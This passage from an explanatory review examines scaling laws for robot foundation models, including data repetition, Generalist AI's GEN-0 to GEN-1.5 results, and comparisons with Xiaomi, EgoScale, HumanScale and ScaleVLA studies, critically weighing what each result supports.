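Pearce and colleagues argue that the reports of loss predicting success poorly come from experiments with fixed datasets, where a model trains on the same examples many times and begins to memorise them. Its loss on unseen data can then worsen while its behaviour improves slightly. A model that trains on each example only once cannot overfit in this way, and its training loss is also a fair estimate of its loss on new data.

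The team allowed up to four passes over the data, because research on language models had found that repeating data this much made little difference. The 894-million-parameter world model, for example, had processed about 295 billion tokens by the point used to test the extrapolation, or about three passes over its 97-billion-token dataset.

The argument is harder to apply to robots. Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. If so, avoiding exact repeats does not guarantee the conditions that Pearce and colleagues rely on.

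A data-constrained scaling law gives repeated data less weight than new data. *Mind to Hand* (2025), the Astribot team's report on a VLA called Lumo-1, uses such a law to study how performance changes with compute. The team built Lumo-1 from an existing 7-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained it on about 407 billion more tokens of image and text data and robot recordings.

The standard version comes from language modelling. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, replaced the amount of data D in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with an effective amount:

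D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of distinct data, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. (The full law discounts excess parameters in a similar way.) Muennighoff and colleagues put R* at about 15.4 for text. Four passes are equivalent to about 3.7U of distinct data, close to the 4U that all-new data would provide, but no number of passes is equivalent to more than about 16.4U.

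U is hard to determine for a robot dataset. Suppose a team makes four training passes over 1,000 hours of recordings. If all 1,000 hours are distinct, the formula gives the equivalent of about 3,700 hours of new data. If the recordings are so similar that they contain only 100 hours of distinct experience, the four passes amount to 40 passes over those 100 hours, and the formula gives about 1,500 hours. The constant may be quite different for robot data, and treating similar recordings as exact copies is only an approximation.

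Repetition could also affect the floors fitted to RoboJEPA. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation and attribute this to training for several passes over a fixed collection. In an appendix, however, they describe the runs as single-pass. If repetition is the cause, the apparent floor is partly due to a shortage of varied recordings, and new data could lower it.

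## What did Generalist AI's GEN-0 show, and do later large models bear it out?

Zholus and colleagues trained RoboJEPA on 6,692 hours of robot action. Generalist AI, a robotics company, had about 40 times as much data for GEN-0, a family of policies it introduced in November 2025. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces.

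Generalist compared models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters by measuring their error in predicting the next action on one long task kept out of training. The 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving, while the two larger ones continued to improve. The company calls the smaller model's plateau ossification, a term from language-model research for when a small model stops improving as it is given more data. Language-model researchers had seen this only in models about a hundred times smaller, so the company suggests that physical skill requires a minimum model size. It describes the change as a "phase transition".

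To study data, the team pretrained models on subsets of different sizes and then fine-tuned each one on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16. The company describes the relationship for a given set of tasks as

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next action after fine-tuning, D is the number of action trajectories used in pretraining, and D_c is a constant. The formula is more useful to a customer than a curve of pretraining loss, because it estimates how much pretraining a particular job needs. As an example, Generalist predicts the error on clothes handling after pretraining on a billion trajectories.

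The company also ran blind A/B trials on real robots, using models fine-tuned on 5.6 hours of task data. Success rates rose with the amount of pretraining. The highest rates, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining the full pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task data. Different people collected the pretraining and fine-tuning data in different places, so overlap between the two does not explain the gains.

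### How much the results can support

The text gives no value for α, which most practical questions depend on. The formula also has no lower limit, which makes a forecast for a billion trajectories riskier.

The evidence for a size threshold is weak. Two of the three models are nearly the same size, so the threshold, if there is one, could lie anywhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters. An ordinary scaling law would also produce much of this pattern. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the error of a model with N parameters falls towards E + A/N^α as training data grows, so every model levels off, and smaller ones do so sooner and at a higher error. Demonstrating a phase transition would require testing several models between those sizes and finding a sudden change from one size to the next.

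Generalist reports compute only as a fraction of what the 7-billion-parameter model used. This does not affect an exponent, but it means readers can't tell how much training the 1-billion-parameter model had received when it stalled. Generalist also doesn't report the number of passes over the data, which could matter if the smaller model was seeing the same recordings repeatedly. No outside group can repeat the experiment, because the company has released neither the data nor the model weights.

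Another of the company's experiments complicates the idea of a law in D alone. The company compared eight pretraining datasets from three suppliers by fine-tuning on ten sets of long tasks, and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. On the dexterity tasks, the errors ranged from 0.00302 to 0.00316, a spread of about 5%. If α were 0.1, reducing the error by that much through volume alone would take about 1.6 times the data. A mixture of two types of data from one supplier gave a higher error than either type alone. The results table doesn't list the size of each dataset, so the effect of quality is hard to separate from that of volume. Still, a curve fitted to one mixture of data may not hold for another.

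Five months later, Generalist overstated the result when it wrote that GEN-0 had shown "for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics". In 2024, Sartor and Thompson had already pooled hundreds of scaling studies, and Lin and colleagues had fitted power laws to trials on a real robot arm. A narrower claim is reasonable, because neither group had measured how pretraining affects error after fine-tuning at anything like GEN-0's scale. In *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026), Ars Technica called GEN-0 a "proof of concept" for scaling laws in robot training, which is closer to what the company demonstrated.

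### Does data still limit robotics?

The GEN-0 report has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The main evidence it gives is that Generalist AI was collecting more than 10,000 hours of data a week. The company seems to have kept up that pace, which would have brought its total to nearly 500,000 hours by April 2026, when it reported having half a million.

People recorded most of this data without using a robot. Generalist says the base models for GEN-0 and GEN-1 used no robot data. Instead, people wore low-cost recording devices while doing ordinary manual work. Many other groups use handheld grippers, which resemble a robot's pincers and carry a camera. Shanghai AI Laboratory says one costs a few hundred dollars, compared with about $20,000 for a complete two-armed teleoperation system. It cites a project in which three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations at 30 locations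 in 12 person-hours. But a handheld gripper does not record the movements of a robot's arm, and it needs extra sensors to record forces.

Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, takes nearly the opposite view. Language model developers could start from existing text, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at about 300 trillion usable tokens. For robots there is "no equivalent stock of good, public robot training data", and Potter thinks a key problem for the field is where that data will come from and how much developers will need. Teleoperation is expensive, and it is also clumsy because operators often can't feel what the robot is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings prove useful.

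The two views differ partly because Potter is describing the data that the field as a whole can obtain, while Generalist is describing its own private collection. Even that collection is small compared with the data used for language and vision. Shanghai AI Laboratory cites an estimate that a person would need 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train vision-language models, while the 270,000 hours of data behind GEN-0 amount to 31 years.

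GEN-0's scaling law also counts against the slogan. If error keeps falling as a power of D, more data still improves the model, and in that sense data still limits it. Generalist has, however, shown that a company can collect manipulation data quickly without robots.

### GEN-1 and GEN-1.5

Generalist released GEN-1 in April 2026, after training it on more than half a million hours of data. It succeeded in 99% of trials on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. These averages match the results for the three tasks that the company reports separately.

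| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. It folded boxes in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task it tried.

The gain from pretraining is convincing, because the first two columns compare the same kind of model with and without it. But the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 can't be mainly due to more data. The dataset grew by a factor of 1.9, while the average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. If data were the only cause, the error exponent would be about −5.8. With Sartor and Thompson's median exponent of −0.217, and no floor on the failure rate, the same growth in data would have lowered it only to about 31%.

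The company also improved pretraining, used reinforcement learning so that the models could learn from their own attempts, added human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. It describes GEN-1 as a system rather than just a set of model weights. A scaling law would predict a better product, but better algorithms would also produce one.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, examines how quickly a pretrained model learns a new task. GEN-1.5 keeps the last 30 seconds of input in memory. An operator can place a demonstration of the task in that memory, recorded by a person with handheld grippers or by the robot itself, and the model then attempts the task without further training. With one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, it succeeded in 59% of trials on average across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking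 money out of a wallet. After ten small weight updates, using five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%.

The company did not train GEN-1.5 specifically to learn from demonstrations in memory, so the ability probably comes from broad pretraining. How it depends on scale is unclear. Pretraining ran for more than eight months in three phases, during which Generalist added data and compute and changed the architecture. The prediction error kept falling, but the curve reflects all these changes together, and Generalist did not fit a scaling law to it. The company also writes that adaptation becomes almost free "past a certain threshold of pretraining", but does not say where that threshold is.

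### Other large datasets

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) is the closest independent test of GEN-0's claim about data. Xiaomi's researchers had more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers and used about 20,000 of them for their scaling experiments. They pretrained a 5-billion-parameter VLA on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of this subset, gave each version the same further training, and tested each on four household tasks in rooms that were not in the training data.

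In Xiaomi's tests, average success across four tasks was 26% without pretraining on actions, 53% with an eighth of the data, 69% with half and 75% with all of it. Going from an eighth of the data to all of it cut the failure rate from 47% to 25%. That gives an error exponent of about −0.30 if the error floor is zero, close to Sartor and Thompson's mean of −0.276. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Xiaomi's team fitted no curve and four tasks are a small sample. The result still supports GEN-0's basic finding that robots perform better after fine-tuning when they have more pretraining data.

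Other groups did fit curves, mostly to data from people. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study led by NVIDIA, trained VLAs on up to 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, with estimated hand movements serving as actions. They trained on five amounts of data, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and fitted

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

with an R² of 0.998. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so D is probably in thousands of hours. On that reading, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested. After fine-tuning on five tasks that require a dexterous robot hand, the average completion score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

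This law is log-linear, so each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, about 0.002. Zheng and colleagues see "no evidence of diminishing returns", but doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 hours takes ten times as many new hours as doubling from 1,000 to 2,000.

A log-linear law also can't continue indefinitely, because the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours. A power law with no error floor, passing through the same two endpoints, has an exponent of −0.16 and stays within 3% of the log-linear curve over the tested range. But at a million hours, the power law predicts an error of 0.008 and the log-linear law predicts 0.003. Even a nearly perfect fit over a twentyfold range therefore does little to show which form is right.

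In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. They pretrained one model on video of people and another on robot recordings, using up to 5,000 hours of each, and then fine-tuned both on the same robot data. On tasks absent from fine-tuning, the error fell from 0.0234 with 100 hours of human video to 0.0204 with 5,000, but stayed near 0.025 with any amount of robot data. On tasks included in fine-tuning, both kinds of pretraining data worked about equally well.

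Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. People move around homes and workshops, while most robot recordings come from a limited number of laboratory setups. People also work faster, so 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 trajectories, compared with about 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. Matching the datasets by hours therefore gave the human video an advantage. In their robot trials, the model pretrained on human video succeeded 90% of the time with unfamiliar objects, compared with 0% for a baseline that was not pretrained on either human video or robot data. The trials therefore do not show that human video works better than robot data.

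The table compares these studies with others from 2026.

| Study | Pretraining data | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Human video | 1,000 to 20,000 | Log-linear fall in error, R² = 0.998 |
| Ma and colleagues | Human video | 100 to 5,000 | Log-linear fall in error, R² = 0.86 on seen tasks and 0.94 on unseen |
| *UniWAM* (2026) | Robot data, with or without as much human video | 250 to 5,000 of robot data | Log-linear fall in error |
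| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Handheld grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 | Success up from 53% to 75% |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) | Robot data | 3,000 to 20,000 | Success up on 25 tasks, with similar trends on three robots |

In the *UniWAM* experiments, adding human video helped only once the dataset reached about 1,000 hours, and it helped more as the dataset grew. The benefit of adding a second source may therefore depend on how much data a team already has. Xiaomi's team also found that its models overfitted on the two smallest datasets, and Zheng and colleagues found the same with 1,000 and 2,000 hours of data.

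Averages can hide differences between skills. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tests models on 100 simple tasks with real robots, without fine-tuning on those tasks. The models were trained on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data. Some skills emerged or improved with more data, while others remained difficult.

Like GEN-0, these studies found that more data helps, but the groups that fitted curves chose a log-linear law rather than a power law. None used as much data as GEN-0's scaling experiments did, so none could test whether a 1-billion-parameter model stops improving at 270,000 hours of data.

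### Larger models and borrowed knowledge

Xiaomi's team also compared models of about 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 20,000 hours. Size affected the prediction error less than data did, so the researchers call data volume "the primary bottleneck". But in the robot trials, success rose from 61% to 75% and then 79% as model size increased. The fourfold increase in size cut the failure rate from 39% to 21%, nearly as large a proportional reduction as the eightfold increase in data produced.

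*StarVLA-α* (2026) similarly compares backbones (the pretrained vision-language models inside VLAs) of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters in simulation. Success on one set of tasks was 52% with the 2-billion-parameter backbone, 70% with 4 billion and 72% with 8 billion. This is compatible with a minimum useful size, but success would also level off if the demonstrations had become the limit.

In both studies, a larger model also brings more knowledge from images and text, which makes the effect of size hard to interpret. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied that knowledge directly in *ScaleVLA*. They froze vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, so that robot training could not change their weights. They then gave each model the same kind of action module, which turns the model's internal features into movements, and trained the module from scratch on the same demonstrations.

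| Backbone | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2B | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8B | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552B | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% |

LIBERO-PRO changes the objects and surroundings in LIBERO's tasks, and RoboCasa simulates kitchens. The 552-billion-parameter model was best on all three benchmarks, but performance didn't rise steadily with size among the smaller models. The 32-billion Qwen model did worse than the 2-billion model from the same family on LIBERO-PRO, and slightly worse on RoboCasa.

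The largest model differs from the rest in more than parameter count. It comes from another developer and represents each observation with 568 tokens instead of 212. It also uses only some of its parameters for each token, and ScaleVLA runs only the first half of its language layers. Better image-text training or finer visual detail could explain part of the model's lead.

On LIBERO's Goal tasks, the borrowed knowledge helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With five demonstrations per task, the 552-billion-parameter model succeeded 77% of the time and a 2-billion-parameter model 39%. With 50 demonstrations, the figures were 95% and 86%. On RoboCasa, however, the largest model's lead over the others grew as Yu and colleagues added demonstrations.

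They also tested three backbones on a real robot plugging in a phone charger. The 552-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the 2-billion-parameter model in 4. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. The two models had similar errors in predicting the demonstrators' actions, so prediction error was a poor guide to the difference in success.

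ScaleVLA doesn't test GEN-0's threshold, because its backbones learned nothing from the robot data. Ossification concerns how much a model can absorb from robot pretraining, and ScaleVLA trained only the action module, which had the same design each time. The third backbone in the charger test came from π0.5, a much smaller VLA already pretrained on a large amount of robot data. With this backbone, the robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. When the charger or power strip was moved to unfamiliar positions, it succeeded in 7 of 15, compared with 8 for the 552-billion-parameter backbone and 5 for the 2-billion-parameter one. These samples are too small to show whether the robot-trained backbone or the 552-billion-parameter one is better.
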